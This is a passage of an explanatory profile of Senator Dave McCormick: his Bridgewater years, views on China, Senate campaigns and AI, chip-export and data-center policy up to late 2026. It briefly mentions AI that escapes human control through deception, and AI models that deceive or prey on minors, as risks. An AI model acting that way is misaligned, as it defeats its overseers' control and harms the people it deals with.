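The total for Pennsylvania companies peaked at $107 million in December 2018, about a tenth of a percent of the money Bridgewater managed. In four of the five years, the fund reported investing more in Pennsylvania companies than it bet against them. At the end of 2018, for example, it had a stake in US Steel worth about $67 million, but by the end of 2021 it was betting against the company. By then it also owned nearly $4 million of stock in Nippon Steel, the Japanese company whose later bid for US Steel McCormick called "a tragedy for our commonwealth."

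McCormick's campaign accused critics of cherry-picking and said that Bridgewater had been a net investor of hundreds of millions of dollars in Pennsylvania companies. It also said that the firm bet on or against broad groups of companies, and that its positions were too small to hurt any company's employees. The figures support the claim that the bets were small, but they also show that the fund treated Pennsylvania companies like any others. Its clients paid for that approach, but it was awkward for a candidate running as a champion of the state's workers. Bernie Hall, who led the steelworkers' union in Pennsylvania and supported McCormick's opponent, said it took "a lot of nerve" for McCormick to ask for votes from people whose companies he had bet against.

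### The 2020 plan for technology and China

McCormick set out most of his current thinking on technology while he was still at Bridgewater. *Economic Might, National Security, and the Future of American Statecraft*, a long article he wrote with Luftig and Cunningham for the May 2020 *Texas National Security Review*, argued that economic policy and national security policy had become inseparable. Its main example was Huawei, the Chinese maker of 5G mobile network equipment. State subsidies helped Huawei undercut its competitors, and the article warned that a country that bought its networks would also expose its data. By the time a government responded with tariffs, one company might already control the market.

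They concluded that Washington should do more to support new technology, but only in certain cases. They wanted it to back:

- markets where the first or largest company is likely to win nearly everything
- early research that costs little and could pay off enormously
- strategic industries that rival governments subsidize heavily
- technologies with important dual-use benefits, such as space launch or advanced energy

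Even then, the article argued, the government should use private money as far as possible, and should consider other remedies, such as strategic reserves or more diverse supply chains, before paying for research. These limits were meant to answer the usual objection to industrial policy, that officials choose badly and favor their friends. The article accepted that some projects would fail and some money would be wasted. *Does the U.S. need more industrial policy?* (Meyer and Murray, 2020) presented the article to business readers as an argument that it does.

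McCormick and his co-authors wrote that the United States was ahead in AI but could lose its lead. They called for more public datasets and wider access to cloud computing, because machine learning depends on both. They also wanted a larger research tax credit and ten times as much money for the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helps the military buy commercial technology. To attract skilled workers, they proposed more H-1B visas, which let companies hire foreign specialists, and incentives for foreign science graduates to stay. McCormick's 2024 platform emphasized education and job training and did not mention visas for skilled workers.

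McCormick and his co-authors supported the export controls that Congress had ordered in 2018 and complained that the Commerce Department was slow to write them. But they warned that controls imposed by the United States alone could backfire, particularly on chips and the machines that make them. American chip companies fund research from their sales, so if they lose Chinese customers while foreign competitors keep selling, they have less to spend on staying ahead and China still gets the chips. Business groups had made much the same objection to McCormick's proposal in 2006. McCormick and his co-authors proposed that the United States act with allies and support American producers at the same time.

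They also wanted stricter screening of foreign investment and tougher enforcement of disclosure rules for foreign companies on American exchanges. Companies that kept breaking the rules might have to leave the exchanges, and "in extreme cases" the U.S. government could limit Americans' purchases of foreign shares. At the time, Bridgewater was increasing its holdings of Chinese companies listed on those exchanges.

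### *Superpower in Peril*

McCormick turned these ideas into a political program in *Superpower in Peril*, published in March 2023, after his first Senate campaign. According to the Newswire press release *NEW BOOK*, he described a global race for talent, technology and data that the United States was losing. His remedies for national decline included better schools and job training, government support for important technologies, and a harder line on China.

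The book kept the article's idea of limiting which technologies the government supports. Michael Allen, a former National Security Council staff member, praised it for spelling out separate roles for government and business. He noted that McCormick would back investment only where the technology was critically important and being first brought a lasting advantage. Allen recommended the book as a playbook for fields including AI, robotics, energy and biotechnology.

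McCormick also used the book to explain his time at Bridgewater. He wrote that the firm had "struggled with this tension" as it expanded in China, and that he and Dalio had "very divergent views" on where China was heading and the threat it posed. In testimony to a House committee in September 2023, he said he had held "deep reservations" about the moral and patriotic hazards of doing business there, but had a duty to get clients the best returns he could. He asked Congress to restrict investment in sectors related to national security. Such a law would settle the conflict, because fund managers would have no duty to make investments that it prohibited.

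### Did he change his mind about China?

Steck called McCormick's position an "about-turn," citing his 2007 remark about American and Chinese success going together. McCormick's campaign said his views had been well documented for years. The 2020 article partly supports the campaign. In it, a year and a half before he ran for office, he described Chinese subsidies, espionage and theft of intellectual property as serious threats.

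His views on investing in China are harder to reconcile. In 2019 he called the relationship with China the "most defining bilateral relationship of our time," according to an Associated Press article that the Pennsylvania Democratic Party reposted in *ICYMI*. In 2020 he treated limits on buying foreign shares as a last resort. By late 2023 he said on a podcast that "we need to stop investing in China." He may have argued for something similar inside Bridgewater, but his public call to restrict investment became much stronger after he left the firm and entered politics.

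McCormick's views on trade had changed less by 2020. He no longer expected open markets to bring China and the United States together, but he still favored trade agreements with friendly countries and wanted tariffs that would punish only known offenders.

### The 2022 primary

McCormick left Bridgewater on January 3, 2022, and ten days later entered the race for the Senate seat of Pat Toomey, a retiring Republican. His main opponent was Mehmet Oz, a surgeon and television host. BloombergQuint's *Bridgewater Baggage, Trump Barbs Overshadow McCormick’s Senate Bid* reported that a group supporting Oz ran a video with the line "Wall Street and China win, Pennsylvania loses." Opponents also attacked McCormick over the FreeMarkets job cuts and his years in Connecticut. McCormick's side called Oz a "Hollywood liberal" and demanded that he give up his Turkish citizenship.

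Both men wanted Donald Trump's endorsement, and in April Trump gave it to Oz, citing the popularity of Oz's television show. McCormick later said Trump had told him he could get the endorsement only by saying the 2020 presidential election had been stolen.

The vote on May 17 was close enough to trigger an automatic recount. McCormick sued to make counties count mail ballots that had arrived on time but lacked the handwritten date that state law required on the outer envelope. He conceded on June 3. Oz won by 420,168 votes to 419,218, a margin of 950, or 0.07 percentage points. A third candidate, Kathy Barnette, took almost a quarter of the vote. Oz then lost the general election to the Democrat John Fetterman by about five points.

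### The 2024 race against Bob Casey

McCormick announced his second campaign in September 2023, this time against Bob Casey, a Democrat who had held the state's other seat since 2007. Trump endorsed him, and he had no opponent in the primary. He blamed Casey and President Biden for inflation, illegal immigration, fentanyl and limits on natural gas, and said that Casey had let the country become dependent on China. In his platform on Ballotpedia, he also promised to serve no more than two terms. He opposed a national abortion ban and supported exceptions for rape, incest and the life of the mother.

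WHYY reported in *McCormick’s hedge fund days are a double-edged sword in Pennsylvania’s Senate race* that Casey repeatedly attacked Bridgewater's Chinese investments in speeches and ads, much as McCormick's Republican rivals had in 2022. McCormick presented his business record as proof that he understood jobs and prices, and called Casey a career politician.

McCormick also faced two disputes about his ties to Pennsylvania. Reporters found in 2023 that he was still spending much of his time at a rented house in Connecticut. McCormick said that his home was in Pittsburgh and that he kept the other house to be near his daughters while they finished school. The second dispute was about his upbringing, which he described as modest and rural. His website accurately called him the son of two teachers but left out that his father had been president of Bloomsburg University and later ran Pennsylvania's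 system of state universities. McCormick answered that his parents had started out as schoolteachers and that he had done farm work as a boy.

McCormick's 2024 campaign raised about $36 million, compared with $20 million in 2022. Outside groups spent heavily on both sides. The Associated Press reported that groups supporting McCormick had raised tens of millions of dollars from the finance world over his two campaigns. The main pro-McCormick group in 2024 was Keystone Renewal PAC, whose large donors included Kenneth Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund firm Citadel.

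Some news organizations called the race for McCormick within two days of the November 5 election, but Casey did not concede until November 21, with a recount under way. Undated mail ballots were again in dispute. McCormick had gone to court to have them counted in 2022, when he was behind, but now that he was ahead his campaign went to court to exclude them.

McCormick won by 15,115 votes, 3,399,295 to 3,384,180, or 48.78 percent to 48.56 percent. Each of the three minor-party candidates received more votes than that margin. Trump carried Pennsylvania the same day by about 120,000 votes.

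## In the Senate since 2025: energy, AI and China

McCormick took his seat on January 3, 2025, and his term runs until January 2031. His office's *Senator Dave McCormick Sworn in to the 119th Congress* (2025) lists his committees as Banking, Energy and Natural Resources, Foreign Relations, Aging and the Joint Economic Committee. The Banking Committee handles export controls, so he can vote on his own bill about renting chips before it reaches the full Senate.

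McCormick has voted with the Republicans on the big party-line questions, including the 2025 tax and spending law and the confirmation of Pete Hegseth as defense secretary. Each passed only because the vice president broke a tie. Most of his technology bills, however, have Democratic co-sponsors.

He also voted against a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which Senator Ted Cruz had proposed as part of the tax and spending bill. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, objected that the plan would restrict the states while Congress seemed unable to act itself. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. McCormick's vote is weak evidence of his own view, because even Cruz voted for removal. Supporters kept trying to revive the idea. The AI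 Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a later attempt to put it into a defense bill.

### The Pittsburgh summit

Two weeks after that vote, McCormick and his wife, Dina Powell McCormick, hosted the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit in Pittsburgh. President Trump and Josh Shapiro, the state's Democratic governor, attended, along with leaders from energy, AI, finance, labor and universities. A year later, in a speech his office published as *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership in Major Address* (2026), McCormick said they had announced $92 billion in new investment and tens of thousands of jobs.

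The $92 billion is a sum of company announcements, and Pennsylvania won't necessarily get all of it. Google's $25 billion, one of the largest items, was for data centers across a regional power grid that covers all or part of 13 states. The total also includes a large gas-fired power plant at Homer City, which developers had already announced in April 2025 and which McCormick holds up as a model.

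McCormick's speech gave no figure for how much the companies had spent or built by July 2026. He said that new gas plants at Homer City and Shippingport "will power data centers" and that each will add a gigawatt to the grid. Two of his best examples were therefore still planned or at most under construction a year after the summit. That is normal for power plants, but the $92 billion can't yet be counted as a result.

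### The July 2026 speech

McCormick gave the speech on July 29, 2026, at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. In May, he had told the Pennsylvania Press Club that this was "the most consequential moment of change in human history," Downard (2026) reported in *McCormick*. In the speech, he said he was skeptical of "doomers" who predict mass unemployment and of utopians who resist any guardrails. He also admitted that he did not understand AI as well as he should.

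He began with workers, saying that early evidence suggests the companies investing most in AI are hiring, but that AI will also eliminate jobs. He recalled the carpet mill in Bloomsburg that employed 2,000 people before globalization led to layoffs. He praised the recent extension of Pell Grants, the federal aid for lower-income students, to short training courses. He also said that Congress and employers must do more, but not what they should do or how much it should cost. The hiring evidence is weaker than it sounds, since companies that invest heavily in AI may be growing anyway, and their hiring doesn't show what happens to jobs at the competitors they displace.

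His second subject was who will own the wealth that AI creates. The richest 1 percent own nearly a third of American wealth, up from less than a quarter in 1989, and the bottom half own 2.5 percent. McCormick expects AI to widen the gap because the returns will go to people who own the models, the shares and the computing power, which is mainly advanced chips in data centers. He rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the industry, which he called "seizing" its equity. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a policy paper from Abdul El-Sayed's Democratic Senate campaign in Michigan, supports public ownership of half the industry and would use the proceeds to pay every American an annual dividend.

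McCormick agrees with Sanders about much of the problem, but his alternative is to help more people become owners through voluntary investment. His models are investment accounts for children and school-choice tax credits. He has yet to work out most of the plan. He conceded that "the scale of this challenge demands more" and asked his audience for ideas.

McCormick would ban social media for children under 16 and "abolish" AI models that groom, sexualize, deceive or prey on minors.

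His fourth subject was national security. He wants to keep the most advanced American technology from China, and he asked the administration to continue acting against theft and large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's. At home, he wants innovation to remain the default, including for models whose weights anyone can download. He wants any government review of new models to be "swift and light," except for models that pose credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks, which should get "extraordinary scrutiny."

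This exception is hard to apply because somebody has to test a model fairly thoroughly to learn whether it belongs in the dangerous group, so a light review could miss the models that need a thorough one. The speech's short list of reasons to look closely at an American model also omits AI that escapes human control through deception. McCormick's own bill on cloud computing includes that danger, but only as a reason to restrict what foreign adversaries do with American chips.

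McCormick suggested setting industry standards through a body like FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, with AI labs, open-source developers, startups, investors, workers and users taking part. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. McCormick did not say whether AI companies would have to join his version. If they could leave whenever they disliked a rule, the body would have little of FINRA's power over its members.

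### "A fool's errand"

McCormick said the country does not need a comprehensive rulebook for AI, and that writing one would be "a fool's errand" because too much is changing and too much is unknown. On the same day, however, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argued in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, written for the Brookings Institution, that many Americans do not trust AI and that only swift action by Congress can restore that trust.

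Some Democrats would go further. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who works with McCormick on robotics, wants government to regulate the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). The airplane comparison is a good reply to McCormick because aviation also changed quickly, and regulators responded by updating the rules and requiring manufacturers to prove each new design safe before it carried passengers. An AI law could likewise specify who must prove what and leave the technical details to an agency.

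McCormick's argument is stronger against a detailed code that Congress would have to amend every year. He himself supports several binding rules on children and on chips. His disagreement with advocates of safety legislation is over whether developers of the most capable models should have legal duties before something goes wrong.

### Data centers and their opponents

McCormick spent the most time on infrastructure. He said that 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters would oppose an AI data center in their community, that local governments had passed more than 300 bans, and that New York's governor had just signed the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centers. He put much of the blame on the industry, saying developers had bought land through shell companies, sent lawyers to hearings and hidden basic details about power and water.

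He proposed a "covenant" between companies and communities, with four conditions:

- Developers pay for the power and transmission they need, and stop asking for tax breaks.
- They protect land and water with efficient cooling, sensible sites and strict compliance with permits.
- They hire locally, buy American goods and support local schools and businesses.
- They disclose power, water, land, timelines and taxes early, while residents can still change the deal.

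These are real concessions to the critics, and the condition on tax breaks would cost developers money, but the covenant is voluntary. For electricity bills, McCormick pointed to a pledge that Trump had promoted as "a strong start." A pledge does not stop a utility from spreading the cost of new lines over all its customers; state regulators or Congress would have to do that. In September 2026 Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed Republican bill meant to protect customers from these costs because they thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

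The covenant also doesn't address Sanders's objection, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, that data centers will make the country more dependent on fossil fuels during a climate crisis. He cites a Meta data center in Louisiana that will use as much electricity as 1.6 million homes. The speech did not mention that developers who meet all four of McCormick's conditions will still add to emissions if they run their data centers on gas, as at Homer City.

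McCormick also noted that Chinese and Russian outlets warn Americans about data centers while Beijing cuts power costs for its own data centers. That may be a reason to be suspicious of the outlets, but it is not evidence that their warnings are wrong. He had just told his audience that the residents' concerns were understandable.

### The article with Fetterman

On October 1, 2026, McCormick and his Democratic colleague John Fetterman published "How to Regulate AI" in The Free Press. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Senators team up on ‘how to regulate AI’* (2026) quotes it at length. The debate had intensified since July. An Anthropic employee had resigned in September, arguing that AI could end humanity, and some industry leaders had called for a slowdown. That same week, AI companies had agreed at the White House to voluntary internal and external safety reviews of new models.

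The senators called the White House accord a "positive starting point" but wrote that more would be needed. They compared AI to a car, which needs brakes and seat belts as well as a gas pedal. Much of the rest repeats the July speech, including the race with China, the damage globalization did to Pennsylvania towns, and the call for all Americans to own a stake in AI.

In his July speech, McCormick called for an age limit on social media and a ban on AI models that prey on children. The article goes further by proposing national safeguards "such as age thresholds for AI usage," which could apply to ordinary chatbots too. Unlike the speech, it puts protections for children and workers first.

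Fetterman's signature makes the position bipartisan, but signing required little change in his views. WHP 580's *Sen. Fetterman Rejects 'AI Doomsdaying', Says China Benefits* (2026) shows that by August he already supported data centers and argued that an American overreaction to AI would help China. The article is better evidence of agreement between two senators who favor building quickly than of compromise with people who want binding safety law.

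### Renting chips through the cloud

McCormick's most important AI bill deals with a gap in the export controls he once administered. For example, a company in Malaysia can legally buy advanced American chips for a data center and rent them over the internet to a company in Beijing, which uses them to train a model. The chips never enter China, and since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security has taken the view that providing cloud computing is not an export.

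Reports suggest that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. That would increase China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60 percent in 2026.

McCormick introduced the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in the Senate in December 2025 with the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons and the Republican Tom Cotton. It would let the Commerce Department require a license for remote access if:

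- the chips or other items are on the Commerce Control List
- the customer is a government, company or person from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a subsidiary of a company based there
- the customer uses a cloud infrastructure service from outside the United States, and from somewhere other than where the items are
- the commerce secretary finds that the use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy

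The bill's examples of such risks include AI models that make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks, and surveillance meant to undermine human rights. The new power would expire after ten years. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), McCormick said the bureau "has no authority to require a license" in these cases.

IAPS supports the bill but considers the Senate version too narrow. That version covers customers who rent the bare machines, but not those who train a model on a managed platform, where the cloud company also supplies the software. A Chinese company could avoid the rule by switching to the same provider's managed platform. The definition may also miss employees who log in from inside the United States, or perhaps from the country where the data center is, since they do not seem to meet the third condition.

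The House version risks reaching too far. It appears to cover finished software delivered over the internet, which could give the Commerce Department clear power over foreign access to American AI models. The department has already tried something similar. According to IAPS, it told Anthropic in a letter that the company needed a license to export two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Anthropic then shut off access. McCormick's narrower text carries less of this risk but is easier to evade.

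Cloud companies have a more practical objection. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could significantly disrupt the compliance systems these companies built on the bureau's old view. McCormick's own 2020 warning about controls that the United States imposes alone also applies, since a Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips may rent Huawei's instead. His bill addresses this only by requiring the department to tell Congress how new rules would affect American competitiveness. Still, the amount of computing Chinese companies rent abroad suggests they don't yet have a good substitute.

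The House passed its version 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. In February, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Senate leaders to prioritize the bill in *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). The Senate has not passed either version.

The administration has meanwhile loosened the rules on selling advanced chips to China and tightened the rules on renting access to them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and introduced case-by-case review. In November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the restrictions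 on renting. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that overseas data centers serving companies from China and some other countries must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries face extra licensing requirements.

The November rule does part of what McCormick wanted without a new law. If he was right that the bureau lacks authority over remote access, companies might challenge parts of the rule in court, and his bill would remove the doubt about that authority. But the bill would not force any administration to use the power, and one willing to sell China fairly advanced chips might not use it much.

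### Permits, cooling and robots

In the July speech, McCormick said that $1.5 trillion in infrastructure investment was waiting for permits, and offered his Unlock American Energy and Jobs Act as the remedy. The bill would speed government approval of power plants, pipelines, transmission lines and other construction. By December he was promoting a permitting bill that the Senate had passed by a large margin in late November.

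McCormick explained the Senate-passed bill in a Fox News Radio interview, *This Is The Single Best Thing We Can Do For Our Economy* (2026). Some federal permits take three to five years. The bill would shorten the process for every kind of energy, from gas to solar, and limit lawsuits against permits already granted. McCormick argued that investors would commit more money if they knew a court was unlikely to stop a project halfway, and that this would make energy cheaper. But people with good grounds to object would have fewer chances to go to court. His interviewer, Guy Benson, noted that many on the left attacked the bill, while some on the right called it a gift to green energy. The House has not yet voted on it.

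The Liquid Cooling for AI Act is a smaller, bipartisan bill. Liquid carries heat away from chips better than air does, so it can reduce the electricity a data center uses for cooling. Whether it also saves water depends on the design, because some systems evaporate water to remove the heat. McCormick says the bill would promote standards that make cooling more energy- and water-efficient. It had not become law when he described it in July 2026.

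He introduced the National Commission on Robotics Act in June 2026 with Republican Todd Young and Democrats Hickenlooper and Martin Heinrich. The commission would study how the United States compares with other countries in robotics, where its supply chains are vulnerable, and how to attract skilled workers, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Senator calls for national commission on robotics* (2026). It would send Congress and the president an interim report after one year and recommendations after two. Carnegie Mellon University and several Pittsburgh robotics organizations support the bill, which would not itself regulate or fund their work.

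### His wife's position at Meta

Dina Powell McCormick joined Meta's board in April 2025, three months before she co-hosted the Pittsburgh summit, and became the company's president and vice chair in January 2026. Meta develops AI models and builds some of the largest data centers in the country. Several of her husband's positions would help the company, including faster permits, light review of most models and support for downloadable ones. In his July speech, he mentioned her as co-host of the summit but did not mention her job.

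A ban on social media for children under 16, however, would hurt Meta directly, since it owns Instagram and Facebook. McCormick also held his general views on technology and energy before she took her position there. He called for more government support for AI in 2020 and ran on expanding natural gas in 2024.

Senate rules bar members from advancing legislation whose principal purpose is to benefit themselves, their immediate family or a small group they belong to. Bills that affect a whole industry usually fall outside that ban, so McCormick can probably work on AI law without breaking the rules. But voters may reasonably want more than compliance from a senator who proposes how government should review AI models while his wife helps run a company that makes them.

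### After the 2026 election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January 2027, McCormick will be in the minority and will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, and Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Bills that have not become law when the present Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. This applies to the House-passed version of the Remote Access Security Act and to the permitting bill.

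McCormick will still have some power to block legislation, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. He defended the filibuster as an important tool a month before the election, according to Mikan (2026), in *Winning the AI Race*. Trump can also veto any bill that passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to push Democrats toward lighter rules than many of them want. That would give McCormick, who already writes technology bills with Democrats, a chance to shape the result if he is willing to accept some legal duties for AI companies.
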